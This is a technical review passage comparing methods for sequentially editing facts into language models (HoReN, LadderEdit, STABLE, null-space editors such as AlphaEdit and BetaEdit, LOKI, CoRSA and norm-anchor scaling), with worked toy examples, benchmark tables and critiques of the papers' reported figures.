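*UltraEdit* (2025) goes beyond 50,000 edits, reporting up to a million written directly into a model's weights. But when Fang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, its locality had fallen to 0.42 after 10,000 edits, so a high edit count doesn't mean the model's unrelated behavior was preserved.

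### HoReN: matching by direction

HoReN keeps GRACE's design, a store of keys and values at one layer of a frozen model, and changes how it compares a question with the keys. It averages the hidden states of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens and scales the average to length 1, so that only the direction matters. The resulting query *q* matches the nearest key *k* if

*q·k > c*

For vectors of length 1, *q·k* is the cosine of the angle between them. On LLaMA-3.1-8B the threshold *c* is 0.85, which allows an angle of up to about 32 degrees.

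In the toy layer, the prime minister's key is (1, 0) and the chancellor's is (0.8, 0.6). In GRACE, the rewording at (1, −0.4) lost its edit when the chancellor edit shrank the radius around the prime minister's key. In HoReN, the rewording matches that key because their cosine is 0.93. The chancellor question has a cosine of 0.8 with the same key, which is too low to match.

If a new edit matches an existing key but has a different answer, HoReN adds a second entry and doesn't shrink the range of inputs the first can match. A rewording that matches both keys gets the later edit's answer only if the later key is nearer. If the answers agree, HoReN retrains the existing value on the new wording and keeps the key.

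The number of tokens averaged affects both generalization and locality. When the average covered the last 30% of the tokens or less, generalization after 1,000 ZsRE edits was only 0.47 to 0.67. With 80% or more, locality fell to between 0.74 and 0.84, which Fang and colleagues attribute to unrelated questions that begin with similar words.

Using angles removes the effect of a hidden state's length, but users still have to tune the threshold for each model. Fang and colleagues use 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B, which allows an angle of up to 57 degrees. Models from the same family need similar thresholds, so a threshold tuned for one is a starting point for the others.

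### One step towards the stored keys

Some rewordings fall just outside the threshold. Before comparing a query with the keys, HoReN therefore moves it slightly towards the keys it already resembles:

*p = softmax(20 × (q·k₁, …, q·kₙ))*

*t = p₁k₁ + … + pₙkₙ, scaled to length 1*

*q′ = 0.9q + 0.1t, scaled to length 1*

The weights *p* favour the nearest keys, *t* is the weighted average of those keys, and *q′* is the query that HoReN compares with the threshold. HoReN stores the original *q* as the key for each new edit. Storing *q′* instead would place each new key a little closer to the old ones, so the keys would gradually bunch together.

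The step comes from Hopfield networks, memories that recover a stored pattern from an imperfect copy. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) introduced a version whose update is the same computation as attention in a transformer. They proved that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern well separated from the others. Their update replaces the query with the weighted average, whereas HoReN moves the query only a tenth of the way toward it.

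Suppose that another rewording of the prime minister question has the hidden state (0.9, −0.6):

- Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.832, −0.555). Its cosine is 0.832 with the prime minister's key and 0.333 with the chancellor's, so it would miss both.
- The softmax gives the prime minister's key about 22,000 times the weight of the chancellor's, so *t* is almost exactly (1, 0).
- The weighted sum is 0.9 × (0.832, −0.555) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.849, −0.499), which becomes (0.862, −0.507) after scaling.

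The cosine with the prime minister's key is now 0.862, and the edit applies.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits, generalization was 0.07 with GRACE's distance test, 0.33 with cosines, and 0.93 with both cosines and the step. Locality was at least 0.99 in all three cases.

The last gain is surprisingly large for such a small movement. Moving a query a tenth of the way towards another vector of length 1 turns it by at most 6.4 degrees. To pass the cosine threshold of 0.85, a query must end up within 32 degrees of a key, so it must have started within about 38 degrees, a cosine of at least 0.79. Roughly 60% of the rewordings must therefore have had cosines between 0.79 and 0.85, and lowering the threshold to 0.79 would probably have caught them too. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.85 when they removed the Hopfield step, so their ablation shows that 0.85 is too strict without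 the step, but not that the step is necessary.

### Why repeating the step pulls in unrelated questions

Fang and colleagues argue that the step is selective because an unrelated query is about equally far from all the keys, so the softmax spreads its weight and the query hardly moves. But HoReN scales the average back to length 1, so the pull is equally strong however widely the weight is spread. In the toy layer, the unrelated question at (0, 1) turns by 4.8 degrees, while the rewording in the example turned by 3.2. The unrelated question stays unmatched because it starts so far from the chancellor's key. Its cosine with that key rises from 0.60 to 0.66, still well below 0.85.

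Repeating the step removes that protection. The cosine rises to 0.72, 0.77, 0.81, 0.84 and, after the sixth step, 0.87. The unrelated question then gets the edit about the chancellor.

Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this for the full update, without damping or rescaling. Define the energy of a query as

*E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β q·kᵢ)*

where *β* is the factor that HoReN sets to 20. Each update lowers the energy by at least half the squared distance that the query moves. The energy can't fall forever, so the movements must shrink, and the query settles at some weighted average of the stored keys. This happens to every query, related or not. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, the query ends up near a single key if that key is well separated from the rest, and near the average of a group if several keys are alike.

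The measurements agree with the theorem even though HoReN uses a damped step. Locality on ZsRE was about 0.95 with two steps, about 0.6 with four, and near 0.07 with eight or more, so with eight or more steps almost every unrelated question was getting an edit. Generalization was best with one to four steps, and reliability hardly changed.

### From ZsRE to questions about the same subjects

The table shows reliability, generalization and locality, in that order, for sequential ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. AlphaEdit collapsed in the same runs (see "STABLE and null-space editing: limits on the update instead of a scope test").

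| Method | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.42 |

After 50,000 edits, HoReN's reliability was still above 0.99 and its generalization above 0.91. Its locality had fallen to 0.89, which means that some unrelated questions matched a stored edit, as with GRACE (see "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree").

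Three other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results up to 10,000 edits. On GPT-OSS-20B, generalization was only 0.66. That model splits its feed-forward layers among experts, so Fang and colleagues attached HoReN to an attention layer, where hidden states may identify facts less well.

ZsRE's out-of-scope questions are easy to reject because they are unrelated to the edits. WikiBigEdit's are harder because Thede and colleagues paired each changed fact with another that resembles it in subject and relation but has a different answer. On these questions, HoReN's locality was 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000, compared with 1.00 after 500 ZsRE edits. Locality is the average share of answer tokens that stay the same, so at least 32% of the questions must have matched an edit when the store held at most 500 entries.

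Fang and colleagues blame the richer wording of WikiBigEdit's prompts, which often mention several entities. The deliberate similarity of the out-of-scope questions seems enough to explain most of the drop in locality, but not why generalization also fell, to about 0.75, so the wording probably matters too. Adjusting the threshold can't fix both problems, because a stricter one would reject more rewordings and a looser one would accept more out-of-scope questions.

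HoReN's lookup also slows queries. With 1,000 edits, a query to LLaMA-3.1-8B took 100 milliseconds with HoReN or GRACE and 30 milliseconds with WISE or AlphaEdit.

### LadderEdit: cutting each adapter down

LadderEdit starts from the largest form of storage, a separate rank-8 adapter for every edit. For LLaMA-3-8B, each adapter has 5.05 million parameters spread over several weight matrices. Yu and colleagues wanted to know how much of each adapter a system has to keep after training.

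Singular value decomposition rewrites an adapter's change to one matrix as a sum of separate terms:

*BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ*

The vectors *uᵢ* have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the vectors *vᵢ*. Each singular value *σᵢ* gives the strength of its term, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first *r* terms gives the closest approximation that rank *r* allows. The adapter's energy is the sum of its squared singular values. If an adapter had two singular values, 3 and 1, its energy would be 10, and the first term alone would retain 90% of it. Each term takes the same space, so a rank-1 version needs an eighth of the storage of a rank-8 adapter.

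Energy measures how much of the matrix remains but not whether the edit still works, so LadderEdit tests the shortened adapter on the edit prompt, some rewordings and unrelated questions. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit restores the next term and tests again, up to the full rank of 8.

In one ZsRE edit, the model must learn that Stanislav Romanov played for the football club Spartak Myjava. It answered "Spartak Mytishchi" with a rank-1 adapter and gave the right club with rank 2, so LadderEdit would keep two terms. The rank-1 adapter had apparently preserved the general form of the answer but not the exact name.

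To save time, LadderEdit predicts a suitable rank before the first test. Its score for rank *r* is

*S(r) = T(r) / (m + ε)*

where *T(r)* is the normalized part of the adapter that rank *r* leaves out, *m* is the smallest margin by which the full adapter passes the three tests, and *ε* is a small constant. LadderEdit first tries the lowest rank whose score is below a threshold, which Yu and colleagues give as 0.05.

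These definitions don't fit the published results. At rank 1, the ZsRE adapters lose about 45% of their energy on average. The margin can't exceed 1, so a typical score would be 0.45 or more, and the rule would almost never propose rank 1. The program presumably scales one of these quantities differently. However, the prediction has little effect on the combined score for the three tests, which was 0.91 with the prediction and 0.89 when Yu and colleagues started every edit at rank 1 and raised the rank only on failure. The simpler rule needed 1.85 tests per edit instead of 1.21.

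### Most edits need only rank 1

After 2,000 edits, the rank-1 version passed the tests for 81.2% of ZsRE edits and 76.4% of CounterFact edits. In a run with 1,000 ZsRE edits, LadderEdit stored 79.4% at rank 1, 16.1% at rank 2 and 0.1% at rank 8. Rank 1 retains little more than half of an adapter's energy, so for most of these edits, a large part of what training puts into the adapter has no effect on the tested answers.

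For 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, storage fell from 100.93 to 19.44 gigabytes, a 5.2-fold reduction. Yu and colleagues also report an 11.8-fold reduction after 50,000 edits, which can't be right if every edit keeps at least one of its eight terms, because the largest possible reduction is then eightfold. They also count storing the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 as a fourfold reduction, but it only halves the space, so the combined reduction should be about tenfold rather than the twentyfold they report.

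The clearest evidence for LadderEdit comes from a test with 512 edits. Yu and colleagues compared it, at equal storage, with keeping 91 full adapters and discarding the other 421. Memory is relative to storing every adapter in full, and the last two columns give the combined score.

| What the system keeps | Memory | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 full adapters | 0.18 | 0.434 | 0.420 |
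| Rank 1 for every edit | 0.12–0.13 | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Mixed ranks, without testing | 0.18 | 0.815 | 0.796 |
| LadderEdit | 0.18 | 0.862 | 0.866 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping an adapter for every edit, since an edit without one usually fails. Using tests to choose which edits get a higher rank adds another five to seven points.

LadderEdit sometimes scored higher than the full adapters. For example, its reliability after 500 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B was 0.97, compared with their 0.85. Yu and colleagues suggest that the dropped terms had overfitted the exact wording of the edit prompt. Their example is weak evidence for this. The target answer was "architect" and the full adapter produced "archaeologist", but the shortened adapter's answer included both words. Small differences between tables also deserve little weight, because the paper gives LadderEdit's average after 2,000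 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B as 0.94, 0.95 and 0.91 in different places.

LadderEdit's internal tests and final evaluation used separate prompts. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same rewordings for both, generalization rose from 0.91 to 0.97. Anyone using LadderEdit would need similar test questions for each new edit, and poorly chosen ones could let a damaged adapter pass.

The savings are only in storage. Training the full adapter takes as much compute as before, and testing raised the time per edit from 86 to 124 milliseconds after 10,000 edits. Yu and colleagues write that LadderEdit becomes the faster option beyond about 2,000 edits, which contradicts those two figures.

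### LadderEdit's main tests supply the right edit

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues give LadderEdit the right edit for each question, as they do for the full adapters that outscored ELDER. This keeps retrieval errors out of the comparison between ways of storing edits. But MELO, ELDER and GRACE had to find their own edits, so LadderEdit's lead over them is weak evidence of how the methods would compare in use.

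The same rule applies to out-of-scope questions, so the model answers them with an adapter switched on. Because LadderEdit has no scope test to reject these questions, its locality of 1.00 on ZsRE means that the adapters barely affected the model's answers to them.

On WikiBigEdit with Qwen2.5-7B, LadderEdit's reliability was 0.77 after 10,000 edits and 0.75 after 50,000, when its generalization was 0.84 and its locality 0.98. Since the model always had the right adapter, the quarter of edits that failed must have done so because of what the adapter contained. Oddly, rewordings scored higher than the edit prompts themselves, as they did in several of the ZsRE runs.

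With full adapters on Mistral-7B, reliability fell from 1.00 after 100 ZsRE edits to 0.81 after 2,000. If each question gets its own frozen adapter, later edits can't interfere with earlier ones, so the number of edits shouldn't affect the score. The later edits may have been harder, or the adapters may have been less separate than the description implies. Scoring the first 100 edits again after all 2,000 would distinguish these explanations.

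An appendix replaces the supplied edit with a retriever that picks the most similar stored edit. The test used 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B.

| How LadderEdit gets the edit | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Contriever-style retriever, trained on edit prompts | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| E5-large, also trained | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| MPNet, without further training | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

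With the first retriever, full adapters lost about as much as LadderEdit's shortened ones, so shortening an adapter doesn't seem to make retrieval errors more damaging. The losses are moderate, but the test used only 1,000 edits, not 50,000. The retriever also always returns an edit, so the test doesn't cover recognizing when none applies, which HoReN often gets wrong on WikiBigEdit.

### Does an edit need an adapter at all?

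HoReN normally stores a plain vector for each edit and adds it to the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Fang and colleagues also tried replacing the vector with a rank-4 adapter. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two versions differed by at most 0.01 in reliability, generalization and locality at 100, 500 and 1,000 edits. At 1,000 edits, the vectors took up 4.09 million parameters and the adapters took up 32.64 million.

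This is expected for a single question. At one token, an adapter adds the vector *BAx*, so a stored vector can have exactly the same effect on the edited question. The adapter can do more only when the input changes, either because the question is different or the model has moved on to later tokens. Reworded questions with short answers offer little opportunity for this.

The eightfold difference in size also depends on using rank 4. On a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768 parameters and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192, only twice as many as a vector. LadderEdit's results suggest that rank 1 would often be enough. But LadderEdit modifies several matrices, so even its rank-1 versions have about 630,000 parameters, roughly 150 times as many as one of HoReN's vectors.

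None of these counts includes HoReN's keys, which both the vector and adapter versions need. Fang and colleagues write that the keys would roughly double the figure for the vectors. If the keys are inputs to the second feed-forward matrix, as the description of the layer implies, each key has 14,336 numbers, and the total would be four and a half times the figure for the vectors alone. Even then, 50,000 edits would take up about 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

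Adapters are more promising for longer answers. In the Hallucination setting, MELO's adapters reproduced whole sentences much better than GRACE's vectors did. Fang and colleagues tested HoReN's vectors on UnKE, a dataset whose answers are several sentences long. The word overlap with the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 after 10 edits and 0.40 after 500. An editor designed for this dataset scored 0.45 and 0.22, so HoReN did better, but its recall was far from complete. They didn't publish a comparison with adapters on UnKE.

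Adapters might also help with closely related questions, because an adapter's output varies with the question and a stored vector doesn't. LadderEdit has a locality of 0.98 on WikiBigEdit with the adapters switched on, but Yu and colleagues describe their out-of-scope questions as unrelated to the edits, so the score may only show that the adapters don't change answers to unrelated questions. The same score on the similar questions that Thede and colleagues built would be strong evidence that adapters help. Running HoReN with vectors and with adapters on those questions would settle the matter.

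### Combining a lookup with compressed adapters

HoReN's lookup could select LadderEdit's adapters, since neither part depends on the details of the other. The two studies suggest that such a system is feasible for tens of thousands of short facts, because most facts need very little storage and a large frozen store can still recognize rewordings. Neither study combines the two methods or tests a lookup among 50,000 edits on questions that closely resemble those edits. HoReN's largest test used ZsRE, and its WikiBigEdit runs stopped at 3,000 edits.

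Changing the same fact twice would leave two entries with identical keys and no rule for choosing between their answers, a problem SoLA also has. HoReN's 50,000 edits don't overlap, so they don't test this case, and Fang and colleagues list such conflicts as future work.

Both systems also apply one edit to each question, as SERAC did, but WikiBigEdit contains questions that need two. For example, one question combines the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. It asks who makes the product that the podcast is named after, without mentioning the iPod. A lookup that returns one edit can supply only one of these facts, and the model would have to know the other already. Neither study reports results on these questions, although both used WikiBigEdit.

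## STABLE and null-space editing: limits on the update instead of a scope test

HoReN and LadderEdit store each edit separately from the base model's weights. Other editors write all their edits into the same weights, so the model needs no lookup and could in principle use several edits to answer one question. But unrelated questions also pass through the edited weights, so these editors have to limit what each update may change to protect the answers to those questions.

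### STABLE: a budget for each update

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, test each update before making it permanent. Their system extends SEAL, a framework that trains a language model to propose its own edits. Each edit first becomes a LoRA adapter of rank 32. STABLE then calculates how much the model would forget with this adapter, using questions from earlier edits, and merges the adapter into the weights if the result is within a budget. The user chooses one of three measures:

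- The loss of exact-match accuracy is the drop in the share of questions that the model answers correctly. A separate language model grades the answers.
- The increase in bits measures lost confidence. The models with and without the adapter each write their own answers, and the score is the rise in the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives to each token it writes. A rise of 0.08 bits means that this probability falls to about 95% of its earlier level, since 2^(−0.08) ≈ 0.95.
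- KL divergence measures how far the predictions have moved. The model with the adapter writes the answers, and the score is the average of log₂(*p′*/*p*), where *p′* is its probability for a token and *p* is the probability without the adapter. A token that has become twice as likely counts as one bit.

Only the first measure tests whether answers are right. A model that is confidently wrong would pass the bits test, and KL divergence also penalizes harmless changes of wording.

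If an update exceeds the budget, STABLE searches for the largest scaling factor between 0.1 and 1 that brings it within the budget. It rejects the update if even 0.1 is too large. In the toy layer from the first section, the full chancellor edit changed the output for the prime minister question from +1 to −0.44, which has the wrong sign. Scaled by 0.6, the edit leaves that output at +0.14 and gives −0.28 for the chancellor question, so both signs are right. But the output for the unrelated input at (0, 1) changes from 0 to −0.65, which STABLE wouldn't detect because it tests only questions from earlier edits.

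Hoy and Celik ran each version 12 times on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight question-answering edits per run. The table gives the average gain in accuracy per edit over the unedited model, measured after all eight edits. The third column shows how many updates STABLE merged in full, how many it scaled down and how many it rejected, leaving out the first update of each run.

| Measure and budget | Average gain (percentage points) | Full / scaled / rejected | Final KL divergence from the base model (bits) |
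|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7% | 5.0 | 43 / 41 / 0 | 1.39 |
| Exact match, 10% | 4.1 | 51 / 33 / 0 | 1.46 |
| Bits, 0.08 | 2.7 | 34 / 50 / 0 | 1.35 |
| Bits, 0.06 | 1.8 | 23 / 59 / 2 | 1.84 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 | 1.9 | 60 / 15 / 9 | 1.56 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 | −2.5 | 42 / 25 / 17 | 1.46 |

In the best result, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 38%. Hoy and Celik report this as a cumulative improvement of 40%, which is the sum of eight gains. The individual scores have standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the three measures is uncertain. More importantly, no run merged every update in full, so the experiment can't show that the budget reduced forgetting.

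The budget also doesn't limit the total change, because it applies to each update separately. With a KL budget of 0.7 bits per update, the final model was 1.56 bits from the base model.

### Updates that preserved inputs cannot see

Null-space editing restricts an update's direction in advance. Let *K* be a matrix whose columns are the hidden states of the inputs to preserve. The layer's outputs for them are *WK*, and an update *Δ* leaves these unchanged if *ΔK* = 0. To guarantee this, the editor finds a projection *P* with *PK* = 0 and allows only updates of the form *DP*, where *D* can be any matrix:

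*(W + DP)K = WK + D(PK) = WK*

The projection removes the part of an input that lies in the span of the preserved hidden states and keeps the part perpendicular to all of them. These perpendicular directions form the null space that the method is named after.

For a low-rank adapter, leaving out the scaling constant, the same calculation is

*(W + BA)K = WK + B(AK)*

The condition *AK* = 0 is therefore sufficient for any *B*, so *B* can be trained without constraints. Training can enforce the condition by replacing the random initial *A* with *AP* and multiplying every gradient for *A* by *P* on the right.

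In the toy layer, suppose the prime minister edit is in place, with *A* = (1, 0), and the editor must preserve its output. The only column of *K* is (1, 0), so *P* sets the first coordinate of every input to zero and keeps the second. The chancellor question, at (0.8, 0.6), has an output of 0.8, which should be −1. The update can use only the second coordinate, so *A* must change by (0, −3), which lowers the output by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The result is *A* = (1, −3), which keeps the prime minister question's output at exactly +1 and is the same solution that training on both edits together would find.

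With the projection, the chancellor edit needs a change of length 3 instead of 1.8. The value for the unrelated input at (0, 1) changes from 0 to −3. Adding that input to *K* would protect it, but the two preserved states would then span the plane, so *P* would be zero and the chancellor edit would be impossible.

### AlphaEdit's leak and BetaEdit's repair

AlphaEdit applies this idea to direct weight edits. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that editing methods typically estimate *K* from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They find the null space of *Kᵀ* from *KKᵀ*, which has the same null space but whose size doesn't grow with the number of facts.

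With so many facts, every direction usually occurs in some hidden state, so no exact null space is left. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions as unused if their singular values in *KKᵀ* are below a threshold such as 0.02. In the toy layer, this is like treating a preserved state of (1, 0.01) as (1, 0). The chancellor update of (0, −3) changes the output for that state by −0.03. One such change is harmless, but a hundred in the same direction would add up to −3.

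*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage as the size of *(W + Δ)K − WK*, where *Δ* is the sum of all updates so far. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout 2,000 CounterFact edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT uses no projection and only penalizes changes to the preserved outputs.

BetaEdit restores that penalty. If *K₁* holds the hidden states for the new edits and *V₁* the outputs they need, BetaEdit minimizes

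*‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + DP)K − WK‖²*

along with a small term for numerical stability. With an exact null space the second part would always be zero, so what it penalizes is the leakage. BetaEdit also adds the hidden states of earlier edits to the preserved set and recalculates *P* every 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit can penalize changes to earlier edits too, but it keeps its original *P*.

The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when Liu and colleagues made them one at a time. Each cell gives the result after 5,000 edits, then after 10,000.

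| Base model and edits | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | 0 / 0 | 89.0 / 73.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | 84.2 / 0 | 97.4 / 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 0 / 0 | 90.3 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | 89.1 / 0 | 96.7 / 92.1 |
| GPT-J-6B, CounterFact | 95.9 / 82.6 | 96.6 / 86.0 |
| GPT-J-6B, ZsRE | 96.5 / 88.3 | 98.9 / 92.5 |

On the newer models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing either part of the remedy reduced CounterFact success to zero by 5,000 edits, but removing them made little difference on GPT-J. The projection that covers earlier edits also kept MEMIT and two related editors working for 10,000 edits, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on AlphaEdit's original design.

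BetaEdit avoids collapse, but on LLaMA3-8B it still cut accuracy on CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts by more than half, from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits. The base model's score is low because an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks it above every other answer.

#### When two edits need the same direction

Null-space methods have particular trouble with facts that change repeatedly. When a new prime minister takes office, the question of who holds the post still produces the same hidden state *k*. If the projection fully protects the earlier edit, then *Pk* = 0, and no permitted update can change the answer. The editor would first have to remove the old edit from the preserved set. Liu and colleagues exclude conflicting edits from their theoretical analysis, and they list handling several edits to the same subject as a weakness of the method.

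The choice of token matters for a similar reason. BetaEdit takes *k* from the last token of the subject's name, which differs between most test edits. When Liu and colleagues instead used the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", success on LLaMA3-8B was only 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000.

EvoEdit updates the projection after every round of edits. It takes the part of the new hidden states that *P* doesn't yet exclude, finds perpendicular unit vectors *Q* that span it, and replaces *P* with *P − QQᵀ*. In the toy layer, protecting the chancellor edit this way would use up the last free direction. LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 directions at the input to the edited matrix, and each edit that needs a new one leaves fewer for later edits. EvoEdit ignores small components, which leaves more directions free but makes the protection approximate again.

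A less strict rule may work better. *Relaxing the Constraints* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blocks updates along the most important directions of earlier edits but only shrinks updates along the others. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, this raised generalization from 90.0% to 93.1% compared with full blocking, but lowered locality from 75.3% to 74.1%.

### LOKI: using the weights instead of stored data

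In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) estimate that calculating AlphaEdit's statistics for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 processor, although AlphaEdit edits only five of those layers. LOKI avoids this step by using the null space of *W*, the weight matrix being edited. *W* has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so it maps at least 10,240 independent directions to zero. LOKI restricts each update to some of these directions, 1,000 in the ZsRE experiments.

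The justification is that training builds up *W* from the training inputs. Eskandar and colleagues prove that if the weights start near zero, *W* ignores every direction that no training input used. But preserving old outputs requires the converse, that no old input uses a direction *W* ignores. Suppose *W* = (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. The input (1, 1) has an output of 1, but LOKI's rule permits an update of (0, −3), which changes the output to −2. If hidden states use every direction to some extent, as Liu and colleagues found, the theorem does not cover the directions LOKI needs.

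The evidence for LOKI is therefore mainly experimental. Its null space was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random one of the same size was, but far from identical to it. LOKI also chooses different layers for each edit, three at a time on ZsRE. It gives priority to layers whose hidden states depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input, and it limits the size of each update.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, LOKI scored 0.91 on reliability, 0.87 on generalization and 0.88 on locality, while AlphaEdit scored 0.76 on reliability and 0.65 on locality. Removing LOKI's projection lowered locality to 0.49, so the projection helps even without a guarantee. But LOKI's locality had been 0.99 after a single edit, which suggests that small errors accumulate here too. Eskandar and colleagues stopped at 1,000 edits, far fewer than the number at which AlphaEdit collapsed in most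 of the BetaEdit tests.

### CoRSA: making an adapter robust to later training

A plain LoRA adapter loses earlier edits as it is trained on new ones. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, try to make each edit harder to undo. Their method, CoRSA, changes how the adapter learns each edit instead of restricting later updates.

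For one edit, let *m* be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. Training on the edit makes this margin positive, with a value *γ*. If later training changes the adapter's parameters by *δ*, the new margin is at least

*γ + ∇m·δ − (κ/2)‖δ‖²*

where *∇m* is the gradient of the margin and *κ* limits how sharply it curves. Suppose that *γ* is 2, the gradient term is −0.5 and *δ* has length 0.5. With *κ* = 4, the margin stays at 1 or more, so the new answer remains ahead. With *κ* = 20, the bound is −1, and the old answer may return. Nobody knows the direction of later updates in advance, so CoRSA tries to increase *γ* and reduce *κ*.

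To increase *γ*, it adds a loss that favours the new answer over the old one. To reduce *κ*, it uses sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this technique moves the parameters slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Training then favours solutions whose loss stays low when the parameters change a little.

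CoRSA also resolves conflicts between its two losses, one for learning the new answer and one for preferring it to the old. If their gradients point in opposing directions, it removes the opposing part of each. This step doesn't compare the gradients of successive edits, so only the larger margin and the flatter solution protect an edit from later ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact and then continued training it on MQuAKE. Forgetting of the CounterFact edits was 23.6% with CoRSA, 35.7% with plain LoRA and 52.9% with MEMIT. When the same facts changed several times, as with a company's successive chief executives, forgetting of other stored facts was 27.5% with CoRSA and 55.3% with plain LoRA. These improvements are substantial, but they come from a few large rounds of training, and an adapter would have many more chances to forget over a stream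 of thousands of single edits.

CoRSA's general-ability score also leaves out questions close to the edits. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.3% before the CounterFact edits and 68.9% after. These scores show that the model kept most of its general ability, but they don't measure whether an edit about Danielle Darrieux changes answers about Michel Rocard.

#### One adapter against five with a router

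Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether several adapters would work better. They divided CounterFact into five parts and trained an adapter on each. A language model wrote a summary of each part, and for every test question it chose the adapter whose summary best matched the question.

| Setup | Generalization (%) |
|---|---|
| One CoRSA adapter for all edits | 66.3 |
| Five CoRSA adapters with a router | 61.9 |
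| Five plain LoRA adapters with a router | 45.4 |

Routing errors caused 94.6% of the 4.3-point gap between the two CoRSA setups, so the separate adapters themselves were nearly as good as the single one. However, the single adapter learned all the edits in one round, so it had no earlier round to forget. A test with five successive rounds would show whether separate adapters prevent more errors by reducing forgetting than they add through routing. The router also always chose an adapter, so the experiment didn't test whether it could recognize an out-of-scope question.

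### Why some shared weights survive 20,000 edits

In the HoReN experiments, AlphaEdit collapsed on LLaMA-3.1-8B during runs of up to 10,000 ZsRE edits. The BetaEdit results also show AlphaEdit failing on Llama models, but working on GPT-J after the same number of edits. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, Liu and colleagues tested much longer sequences and found that collapse usually accompanied rapid growth of the edited weights.

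The growth follows from how these editors write a fact. Suppose that an edit changes the output for hidden state *k* from *v_old* to *v_new* and leaves the outputs for all perpendicular inputs alone. The squared size of the weight matrix then changes as follows:

*‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²*

The toy layer's first update sequence gives the same result. The layer's weights were (1, 0), with a squared length of 1, and the chancellor edit changed an output of 0.8 to −1. The formula gives 1 + (1 − 0.64) = 1.36, which is the squared length of the edited weights, (−0.44, −1.08).

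In a real model, larger weights lead the editor to choose larger new outputs, which enlarge the weights further. Liu and colleagues measured roughly exponential growth on Llama-3 and GPT-J. Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), rescales every new output to a fixed length without changing its direction. They estimate this length from trial edits on the unedited model. The rescaling takes one extra line of code.

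On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit collapsed after about 4,000 CounterFact edits without NAS, but with NAS it reached the end of the dataset without collapsing. MEMIT still collapsed with NAS, though after 1,500 edits instead of 400, so weight growth can't be the only cause of collapse. The table shows success rates in percent after 20,877 CounterFact edits or 19,086 ZsRE edits, all made one at a time. The middle column gives the score on CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts.

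| Base model | CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit / NAS | Out-of-scope prompts, unedited / AlphaEdit / NAS | ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit / NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3 / 98.0 | 89.8 / 50.0 / 60.4 | 22.3 / 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 / 90.4 | 86.2 / 69.0 / 73.2 | 97.3 / 96.8 |
| GPT-J | 62.7 / 98.7 | 83.7 / 54.7 / 60.8 | 86.1 / 92.1 |

Shared weights can therefore hold about 20,000 edits, and on Qwen2.5-7B even plain AlphaEdit kept nearly all the ZsRE edits. HoReN's comparison is good evidence against AlphaEdit on the Llama model it tested, but not against shared-weight editing in general.

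The scores on out-of-scope prompts are much less encouraging. On CounterFact, collapsed models score close to 50, probably because the measure only compares the probabilities of two answers. With NAS, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 89.8 to 60.4, losing about three quarters of its margin over chance. On ZsRE, whose out-of-scope questions are unrelated to the edits, the model's score stayed at 32.

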